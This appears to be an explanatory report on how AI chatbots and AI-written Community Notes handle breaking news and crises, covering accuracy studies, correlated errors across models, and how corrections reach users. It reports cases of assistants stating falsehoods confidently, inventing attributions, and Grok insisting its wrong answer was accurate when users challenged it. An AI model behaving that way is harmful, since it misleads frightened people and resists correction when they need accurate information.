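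The assistants do not seem to have read the feed at all, so these errors were neither copied from it nor caused by summarising it badly. Claude had the same gap in its knowledge but avoided the error by searching. The simplest precaution is to require an assistant to search before it denies any recent event and, if the search fails, to say that it does not know.

Searching helps less when the question is about a picture. In June 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people thought it looked AI-generated and gave it to ChatGPT, which told them it was fake. They accused Newsom of sharing a fake image, until a team led by Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, authenticated the photograph. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts*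 reports this case and describes how NPR showed war pictures to several assistants. Claude said it could not authenticate them either way. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one picture was not from the current conflict, but linked it to the wrong military operations.

Before its longer trial, Full Fact had reported a similar mistake by Grok, which misidentified a video of a London rally as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. The Metropolitan Police had published the video themselves, so preferring official sources should have prevented the mistake.

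### Tests of newer models

Most of the systems in these studies have since been replaced, and more recent results are mixed. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked the six most widely used chatbots in the United States 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral, and half were worded as if the story were true. One of the latter was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

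On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots left stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Bing's failed more often than they succeeded. Google said the questions were rare and did not represent normal use.

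Some answers included the right caution but gave it too late. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and someone who needs to decide quickly may well not read that far.

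All 15 stories were false, so an assistant that denied everything would have had a perfect score, but it would have been wrong about most of the rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues could settle. The question about the monastery has the same form as WIRED's question about Maduro, and nothing in the wording shows which event is real. Making a model more suspicious of surprising questions would help it reject the false event but also make it more likely to deny the real one. NewsGuard had also already fact-checked all 15 stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about work in which AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, conditions typical of the first hour of a crisis.

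*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from May 2026, measured false statements of any kind. It gave 3,135 questions about politics and current events to four models with web search. At least one false claim appeared in 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers, 24.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 41.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 42.9% of Grok 4.3's.

This is partly because the answers were long. Claude's contained an average of 17 checkable claims and Grok's contained 19, so even with an error rate of only about 4% per claim for both, many answers had at least one error. In an emergency, a shorter answer is safer and quicker to read, provided it makes clear what is uncertain.

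The ranking is less certain than it looks. The AI judge was built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 was partly marking its own work. The judge also tended to call some true claims false. However, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of its disagreements with human experts and found that it was right or had a reasonable case in 60% of them. GPT-5 came last among the leading models in the February test, while GPT-5.5 came first in May. The tests are too different to measure the improvement, but a result for one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next.

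Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has measured how often models released since the summer of 2026 guess when they do not know an answer. It asks them factual questions, which they must answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 68% as the highest share of correct answers, for Claude Fable 5.1, so even the best models often face a question they cannot answer. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of those questions on which a model guesses wrongly instead of declining.

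The company's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put this rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November, reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At these rates, Argon would give wrong answers to four of every hundred questions it could not answer, and Astra to 59.

An assistant that seldom guesses should be more willing to say that nobody has confirmed a second gunman. But the test covers settled facts, without a live feed. If a search turns up the curator's confident but false post, the model can repeat the claim without guessing.

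## Whether one model's uniform output acts like a curator's reach

A curator can mislead many people at once because they all follow one account, and an AI model could do the same if many people asked it the same question. The comparison holds only if many people get crisis news from a few models, each model tells them all much the same thing, and other models would have made the same mistake.

### How many people get news from AI

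ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, who send it roughly a fifth as many search-like questions as Google receives. OpenAI's Adam Fry gave both figures to the newsletter Big Technology, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Like a curator's follower count, this user total is a poor guide to reach, because most of those people will not ask about a particular attack.

Surveys about news give much smaller numbers. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 17% did in the youngest age group. Only 1% of all respondents called chatbots their main news source. About a third of those who used chatbots for news did so to get the latest stories, or roughly one respondent in thirty. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record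 low* (2026) reported that 54% got news from social media and video networks, where curators work. These figures describe ordinary weeks, and more people may turn to a chatbot in the hours after an attack.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have a larger audience because people see them without having to choose them. By Google's count, more than two billion people do. But Google says it holds them back on "rapidly evolving" topics, and outside tests are broadly consistent with this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found summaries for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. In an earlier test, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found them for only 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the past five days.

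The wording of a search may also matter. Xu and colleagues got a summary for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. Someone who types "is there a second gunman in the shopping centre?" may be more likely to see a summary than someone who types "shopping centre shooting", who will probably see links to news stories.

Google can also change its policy on when to show AI answers. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared results for the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid searches with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%, and the number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229. If Google lifted its restrictions on breaking news, the audience for one summary of an attack could grow just as quickly.

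### One relay or twenty

Suppose N people want to know whether a report is true, and they divide equally among K relays, which may be curators or AI models. Each relay has a probability p of giving its readers the wrong answer. The correlation between the relays' errors is ρ, which is 0 if they go wrong independently and 1 if they always go wrong together. Then:

expected number misled = pN

variance = p(1 − p)N²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

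The expected number does not depend on K or ρ. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how much the number typically differs from that average. The table uses a million readers and a 5% chance of error.

| Relays | Average number misled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50,000 | 218,000 |
| Twenty, independent | 50,000 | 49,000 |
| Twenty, with ρ = 0.5 | 50,000 | 158,000 |

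With one relay, five reports in a hundred mislead all one million readers and the rest mislead nobody. With twenty independent relays, about 64 reports in a hundred mislead at least 50,000 people, but fewer than two in a hundred mislead 200,000 or more. Uniform output therefore makes very large failures more likely without raising the average number of readers misled per report.

Correlation between relays removes most of the protection that having many of them offers. At ρ = 0.5, the number of people misled by twenty relays varies as much as it would with two independent ones. Adding more relays hardly helps, because the standard deviation never falls below about 154,000.

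In a crisis, harm can grow faster than the number of people misled, so misleading a million people once can be worse than misleading 50,000 people twenty times. A few dozen frightened parents could not have overloaded the telephone network in Veracruz, for example. People who get different answers can also argue about them, but nobody on a street has a reason to object if everyone there has the same wrong answer.

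A single relay may still be better if it is more accurate. If one model is wrong 3% of the time and the twenty curators are wrong 5% of the time, the average number of people misled falls from 50,000 to 30,000. But with the single model, 3% of reports mislead everyone.

Some of the twenty curators copied one another and others drew on the same news outlets, so they were not independent relays either. A model that replaced accounts like these would add less risk than the first two rows of the table suggest.

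### What the theory of monoculture covers

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. The best-known analysis, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

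In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm goes first. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it had made its own ranking, it would have had a separate opinion about who was best.

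The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is on average better than that list's second choice. It also assumes that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings and is each firm's best option whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

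This loss occurs because only one firm can hire the best candidate. Two people can read the same accurate answer about a gunman without either losing anything, so the theorem does not cover most questions in a crisis. A similar loss could occur when people compete, for example if thousands of drivers asked one assistant for the quickest road out of a wildfire. Even for hiring, the later *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there, though it does not settle whether the same is true in other models.

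The older worry about monoculture applies more directly to news. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe it as the danger that everyone who relies on the same algorithm fails together under adverse conditions. The first half-hour of an attack, when many posts are copied and few facts have been checked, is a good example of such conditions.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

When one model makes an error, people who use other models can contradict it if those models get the answer right. Most research on whether models make the same errors uses exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the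 time. On a second set, which mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them. Improving the models could therefore lower p and raise ρ at the same time. Fewer reports would then mislead anyone, but those that did would mislead users of several assistants.

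Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 newer models. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement partly from how often the other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement within pairs averaged about 0.14.

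That is much less alarming than 60%, but the correction discounts mistakes that nearly all the models tend to make. Those mistakes matter most to readers, because switching to another assistant would not avoid them.

Tieman and Markou also compared how the models wrote, using software that compresses two texts together to measure how much they have in common. The pairs of models that wrote most differently scored 0.086 for shared failures, and the most similar pairs scored 0.167. A company that uses one model to check another might do better with two that write very differently, although Tieman and Markou did not test this.

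An unverified alert is closer to a forecast than to an exam question, which has a settled answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes". If they judged alerts the same way, they would all tend towards false alarms.

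With three relays and ρ = 0.77, the standard deviation in the example would be about 201,000, not much lower than with one. But 0.77 is probably too high for this purpose. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 30% chance will be off by the same amount whatever happens. The three models are also old.

The study found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus forecasts moved in the models' direction, but they may have done so because they were moving towards the right answer. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are skilled forecasters, who may defer to a chatbot less than a frightened parent would.

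*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that readers can avoid errors by asking several assistants and believing the majority. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones may also explain part of the gap between the majority vote and the best model.

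Models seem to share some kinds of invention more than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied the names of software components that models made up when writing programs in the Rust language. About 55% of the false names for modules, which are sections of a program, came from more than one model, compared with only about 25% of the other false names. The study suggests that the shared names come from gaps in training data, while the rest depend more on the context and the model. If crisis answers follow the same pattern, an error that an assistant introduces, such as a wrong city, may often stay within that assistant. An error inherited from a post can appear in every assistant that reads the post.

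Weaknesses in search can also produce shared errors. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested drew on different pools of sources, yet products from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions on Hindi questions. The team suspects that the chatbots share a weakness in finding Hindi news. Assistants that share a search index are linked even more directly, because a false report at the top of its results would reach all of them.

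### Whether one model gives everyone the same answer

DFRLab found that Grok both confirmed and denied damage to Ben Gurion Airport within the same minute, so one model can give contradictory answers. One reason may be that identical questions do not always retrieve the same sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports on 100 searches that researchers sent to Google twice at the same moment. The overlap, meaning the number of sources in both results divided by the number in either, was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for the Gemini chatbot. For AI Overviews, it fell to 0.55 when one search came from a phone and the other from a desktop computer.

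*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found even less overlap in the websites that AI search services cited on repeated runs: about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity.

AI systems can give the same answer from different sources. An audit of AI search on Reddit, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), found that answers were often worded similarly even when the sources changed substantially. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports that a company's document search system usually gave the same answer in different words, although it found the correct page on every run for only 50.9% of questions. In a crisis, most of the sources may be repeating one curator, so a different selection would contain the same mistake.

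Searching seems to make answers less consistent. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a chat interface to repeat questions from a social bias test. The answer changed between runs for 21.2% of the questions with search and 14.7% without it. The correct answers to those questions do not change with the news, so answers about a live event could vary more.

The formula can also describe a model whose answers vary, if each answer counts as a separate relay. A million readers then have a million relays, and the standard deviation is about 218,000 × √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two answers. At ρ = 0.8 it is 195,000, and even at ρ = 0.1 it is 69,000, more than with twenty independent relays. It would match those twenty relays only if ρ fell to about 0.05. So a model can still cause unusually large failures when many of its users get different answers.

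A page of ordinary search results may show a police denial directly below a report of a gunman. When an AI assistant gives conflicting answers, each user normally sees only one of them and may not discover the disagreement without talking to someone who got a different answer. Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI search results than in ordinary ones in every subject they examined.

### How few people see most of Grok's replies

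Grok might act more like a curator than a private chatbot does, because other people on X can read the answers it gives to one user. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months in which users could call on Grok in a conversation. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

One reason is that about 80% of the requests came in replies to existing conversations, where casual readers rarely look. Most people were also only trying Grok out, since 76.8% of the users in the sample asked it just once. *Fact-check?* counted 30,390 Grok answers under 29,294 posts, so a typical post drew only about one.

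The fake airport video was unusual in that hundreds of people asked Grok about the same post. If each of Grok's 312 replies had the median 44 views, together they had about 14,000 views, or 0.2% of the video's 6.8 million. The true total was probably higher, because the video was unusually popular and the median does not reflect the few replies that many people see. Even so, the original post probably reached far more people than Grok's mistakes about it.

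Requests to verify a claim also tend to come late, with a median delay of about six hours after the post appeared. Much of the sharing is usually over by then, so Grok probably affects whether people believe a rumour more than how many people hear it.

Bobek and colleagues' sample covers Grok's early months, and habits may have changed since. It also includes all kinds of requests. Only 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, and 9.5% of the exchanges concerned war, so the typical reply in a crisis could have a larger audience than the typical reply in the sample.

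An answer in a private chat usually has only one reader, and no repost button that would show it to that reader's followers.

### When everyone does get the same text

Headlines and push alerts fit the comparison much better. Everyone who saw Grok's false headline about missiles hitting Tel Aviv read the same sentence. Push alerts also send the same text to many people, although an app like CrimeRadar divides its audience by location. In both cases, a single relay spreads its errors to its whole audience, as a curator does.

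AI Overviews can show a huge audience an answer based on a single bad source. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* describes a search for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, made before the match took place. The overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical account, said he had won. The overview inherited its error from that post, and the other citations made it look better supported than it was. It is unknown how many other people saw the answer, and differences between repeated searches suggest that some may have seen another version.

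A company can make answers more uniform by *caching* them, or saving an answer and showing it to the next person who asks the same question. Caching saves computing time, but it can also preserve a mistake after the facts have changed. The variation between simultaneous searches suggests that Google does not always reuse saved answers. It might have more reason to reuse them when millions of people ask about one event within a few minutes, but the audits did not test that.

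People can also make private answers public by sharing them as proof, as they did when ChatGPT wrongly told users that Newsom's photograph of sleeping troops was fake. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) examined 50 public replies that used Grok's answers to correct false claims, including claims that mass shootings had been staged. The replies were selected for comparison with 50 corrections that people had written themselves, so the study does not measure how common such replies are or how many people see them.

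A screenshot of a model's answer can spread widely even if the model has few users. If a curator with half a million followers posts one, the answer gains the curator's reach as well as whatever trust people place in the assistant. The followers cannot tell from the screenshot whether someone else who asked the same question got the opposite answer.

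## How corrections reach AI answers

After the police denial at 14:45, the curator can delete the post about a second gunman or add the police statement underneath, and people who open the post later will see the change. An AI assistant has no single post to correct, because its answers from 14:20 are spread across thousands of separate chats. Those answers and any screenshots of them stay as they were, and the police statement can affect only the answers the assistant writes from then on.

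### From the denial to the next answer

Even the assistant's next answer may not reflect a police denial. The police have to publish the denial, a search system has to index it, the assistant has to retrieve it, and the model has to use it. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the next answer would reflect the denial about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If one in ten of the people given a wrong answer asked again, the assistant would correct fewer than 7% of those it had misinformed.

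Indexing can fail when a website blocks the programs that AI companies use to copy pages. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these programs and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Fact-checkers can add ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that identify for search engines the claim an article examines and its conclusion. Retrieval fails if the assistant does not search, as probably happened when ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro.

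An assistant can also find the correct information and still give the old answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed since February 2026, too recently for the models to have learned them in training. In August they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site. His successor had taken over the job five months earlier.

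Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In a second test, seven model set-ups received the same ten results for each fact, always including an up-to-date page. Answers based on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. That gap could partly reflect differences between the models or the questions, but Walters and colleagues also tried giving models the right page directly. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when it was given the page. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 when given the page, down from 16.

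The team then tracked how strongly qwen3-8b favoured each answer at successive stages of its processing. In the failures, the model favoured a footballer's new club for a while, then switched to his old club near the end. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to override what it had already learned.

With search, the models still got 86% to 95% of direct questions right. But most of these facts had been settled for weeks or months, whereas a five-minute-old police denial competes with thousands of fresh copies of the rumour. Assistants had trouble with breaking stories even after the events had stopped developing, according to Tech Brew's (2025) report on a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC.

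### People who already have the wrong answer

After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok at first called the video of the shooting a "meme edit". By the next morning it acknowledged that Kirk was dead, but still mentioned an "unrelated" meme video, according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. Grok also repeated the name of a Canadian man whom X users had wrongly identified as the gunman. Correcting the error the next day does little to help him if the people who read his name never see the correction.

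Users who know that an answer is wrong can challenge it, but the assistant may not correct it. rdnewsNOW reported that when people objected to Grok's claim that Mark Carney had never been Canada's prime minister, it replied, "My previous response is accurate." Someone who was unsure could easily have taken this as confirmation.

X notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post once a Community Note has been visible under it for 24 hours, and notifies the post's author after six hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. People who only read the post are not notified. If the note appears 15.3 hours after the post, the median that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found, users who engaged with the post would hear about the note some 39 hours after the post. In July 2026 Musk announced that X would send direct messages instead, which are harder to overlook,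 but he gave no date.

Someone who tags Grok under a post is replying to that post, so they should also be notified if it gets a note. But the notification is about the post, not Grok's answer. If Grok has wrongly dismissed a true warning, there will usually be no notification, because X shows notes only on posts that volunteers consider misleading.

None of the assistants discussed so far is known to contact users when an answer it gave them later proves wrong. The companies that run them are better placed to do this than a curator, who cannot tell which followers read a post. A company may have a record of who asked what and which sources each answer used. When the police deny the report of a gunman, the company could find the answers that relied on it and send a short correction to the users who received them. This would mean keeping and searching records of private conversations, which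 many people would dislike, and a mistaken correction would reach all those users at once. Corrections may still be worth offering for warnings about immediate danger, to users who agree to receive them and to have their records used this way.

### What people get when they ask Grok

In *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren compare what Grok and Community Notes offered people who doubted the same posts. They collected 47,899 verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". After they excluded requests about replies and about posts that had since disappeared, 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts remained.

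| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with an answer or a displayed note | 24,439 (83%) | 968 (3.3%) |
| Median wait | 59 seconds after a request | 7.3 hours after the first request |
| Can publicly confirm a true post | Yes | No |
| Basis of the verdict | The model's own judgement | Ratings from volunteers with different viewpoints |

Grok may have answered more often than the table shows, because the researchers could not recover every reply. Its speed is an advantage, and it has become faster since spring 2025, when Bobek and colleagues measured a median response time of 2.68 minutes. But response time is counted from when someone asks, which is often hours after the post appeared.

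Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. For posts about war and geopolitics, the figure was 50.8%. If Grok was roughly right, people doubt accurate posts about as often as false ones, and a system that only flags falsehoods cannot help with about half of the posts they ask about. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes saying that a queried post was accurate, and X displayed none of them.

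These are Grok's own verdicts, however, and nobody checked all the posts independently. For comparison, Wack and Warren gave 600 requests to Perplexity. Where Perplexity reached a clear conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, about 18 of every 100 clear verdicts from Grok would be wrong. Because the errors go in both directions, they largely cancel out in the overall share of true posts, but each one still gives someone a wrong answer. The two systems may also make the same mistakes, in which case the true error rate would be higher.

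Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support. Someone who reads only that "reports confirm" a second gunman cannot tell whether those reports are independent.

Grok and Community Notes sometimes contradict each other. X displayed notes on 152 of the posts that Grok had rated true. More than half of those notes said the post's central claim was false, while over a third accepted the claim but objected to its framing, context or details. The study does not establish which was right when they conflicted.

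### Fast answers and slow checking

Grok's replies about the fake airport video improved after a Community Note appeared. But notes seldom appear early enough to inform Grok's first reply. In Wack and Warren's data, only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before the first person asked Grok.

During the 2026 war, professional fact-checkers filled part of this gap. Factnameh, ASL19's fact-checking service, published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and the ceasefire on 8 April. Its staff began tracing footage of the school in Minab within hours of the strike. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times on 28 February and 214 times on 1 March. If these are daily totals, almost two-thirds of the 560 wartime mentions came in the first two days, when people most needed reliable information.

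An AI assistant can bring a small organisation's work to many people who would never have visited its website. An answer that mentions a fact-check may not have relied on it. But where Grok did rely on Factnameh, it could reply within a minute only because someone had already spent hours working out where the footage was filmed.

In the first minutes of an alarm there may be no such work to retrieve. A reply within a minute is then useful only if it makes clear that nobody knows yet. Of the posts Grok answered, its main verdict was a refusal or a statement that it could not verify the claim on only 2.1%, and mixed or partial on another 20.0%. Good evidence may have existed about many of these posts by the time people asked, so the low figure is not necessarily a fault. But an assistant that behaved the same way at 14:20 in the shopping centre would almost always say something more definite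 than the evidence allowed.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested one on real users. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about posts people had flagged. GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. The system wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for 6.9% because there was too little evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with ones people had written on the same posts.

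| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed by X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Helpfulness score from the same raters | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The 42,521 volunteers gave 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral volunteers rated the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones. The advantage shrank among people with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. X displayed fewer of the AI notes, probably in part because they came later, since the system had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and so collected fewer ratings. To allow for the delay, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes still scored slightly higher.

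The volunteers judged helpfulness, which is not the same as accuracy, and they were not professional fact-checkers. The AI system did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It also sometimes corrected posts that were jokes. Li and Bakker expect people to do better than AI on rapidly changing events, but they did not test this.

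AI writers soon became much more important to the system. According to Indicator, eight of them wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. SpaceXAI, which runs the system, has its own AI writer. That writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June, according to a paper by company employees (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined.

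Using AI to write notes faster has not removed the wait for volunteers to rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that, among notes that got a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for those written by AI and 6.3 hours for those written by people. The AI notes also relied heavily on Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and other organisations whose staff had done the original checking. They could only call a post misleading, so they could not confirm true warnings.

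The ratings stop some bad notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one that said an incident in September 2025 happened "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", which apparently did not account for his second term. Volunteers kept it from being displayed. Miller and colleagues' note writer also monitors the ratings of its notes, deletes those that seem likely to fail and may submit a revised version after one hour and again after three. But a note can do harm before anyone approves or deletes it.

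### AI answers as evidence

On 18 October 2025, the American broadcaster MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd at a "No Kings" protest against President Trump in Boston. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a Community Note saying the footage was from 2017. Volunteers never approved the note, so most X users could not see it. Two days after the protest, Copeland, Ma and Malhotra of BBC Verify reported that Grok had nevertheless repeated the claim several times, apparently relying on the draft note.

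People then shared screenshots of the draft and Grok's answers as proof that MSNBC had deceived its viewers. Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". The footage was genuine, and PolitiFact found that four Boston television stations had shown similar views that day. The AI writer had wrongly rejected the footage, and Grok seems to have picked up the error from the draft. Someone reading X could take the note, the chatbot and the senator for three separate sources, although they may all have depended on one draft.

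The correction spread through some of the same channels as the error. After a BBC Verify journalist posted on X, Grok changed its answer and began citing BBC Verify. The AI writer later posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake, and Cruz's post disappeared. The screenshots in other people's posts did not change, and it is unknown how many people who saw them learned that the footage was real.

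Boston may not be an isolated case, because proposed notes are available much earlier than approved ones. In Wack and Warren's data, about 2,080 posts already had at least one proposed note when someone first asked Grok, while 55 had a displayed note. How often Grok reads proposed notes is not public. If it does so routinely, it will usually read text that volunteers have not yet approved.

People also use Grok's answers as evidence when they write notes. In a May 2025 note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2025), the writer called a post "Apparently false, as even grok says". Of the human-written notes that Li and Bakker studied, 2.6% linked to Grok. A mistake by Grok could therefore enter a note and reappear in Grok's later answers, although no published case documents this full sequence.

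When AI answers and social media posts repeat each other's claims, it is often impossible to tell where a claim began. When Grok attributed the footage from Minab to an attack in Pakistan, posts on X were making similar claims. Grok may have taken the claim from those posts, or the people who wrote them may have got it from Grok.

In spring 2025, Bobek and colleagues found no sign that repeated questions to Grok made a post more likely to get a note. X has since connected Grok and Community Notes more closely. Miller and colleagues report that a question such as "@grok is this true?" can now help put a post in a queue for AI note writers. This gets doubtful posts to these writers sooner. But the largest of them is built on Grok models, so a proposed note that agrees with Grok's reply is weak corroboration. Volunteers' ratings are a more independent check, as long as the volunteers do not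 rely on Grok themselves.

AI-written material also reaches assistants through the wider web. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified as AI-generated about 16% of the sources that four AI search services cited in answers about politics, health and the environment. AI-generated text can be accurate, and the figure does not show how much of this text began as an assistant's answer to a question.

Relying on AI answers could also reduce how much checking people do. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that covered the three months after X users could first call on Grok in conversations. Requests for notes and the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below what earlier trends predicted. Other factors may have contributed to the drop, and the drop may not have continued. R Street Institute found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month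 between September 2025 and March 2026, even as AI writers multiplied.

A simple model shows why repeated AI answers matter most after a correction. Suppose that a share f of each hour's answers repeats what AI answers said in the previous hour, and that all the others draw on the correction and are right. Then:

share of answers still wrong after t hours = share wrong at the start × fᵗ

If 30% of answers are wrong when the correction appears and f is 0.2, about 1% are still wrong two hours later. If f is 0.8, 19% are still wrong after two hours and about 10% after five. Nobody has measured f for a real event, and it probably varies between products.

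An assistant can lower f by excluding other AI answers and unapproved notes from its evidence, or by opening the sources they cite before repeating their claims. Opening the sources would probably have been enough in the Boston case, because the draft note listed three links about protests in 2017 and none supported its claim about the footage.
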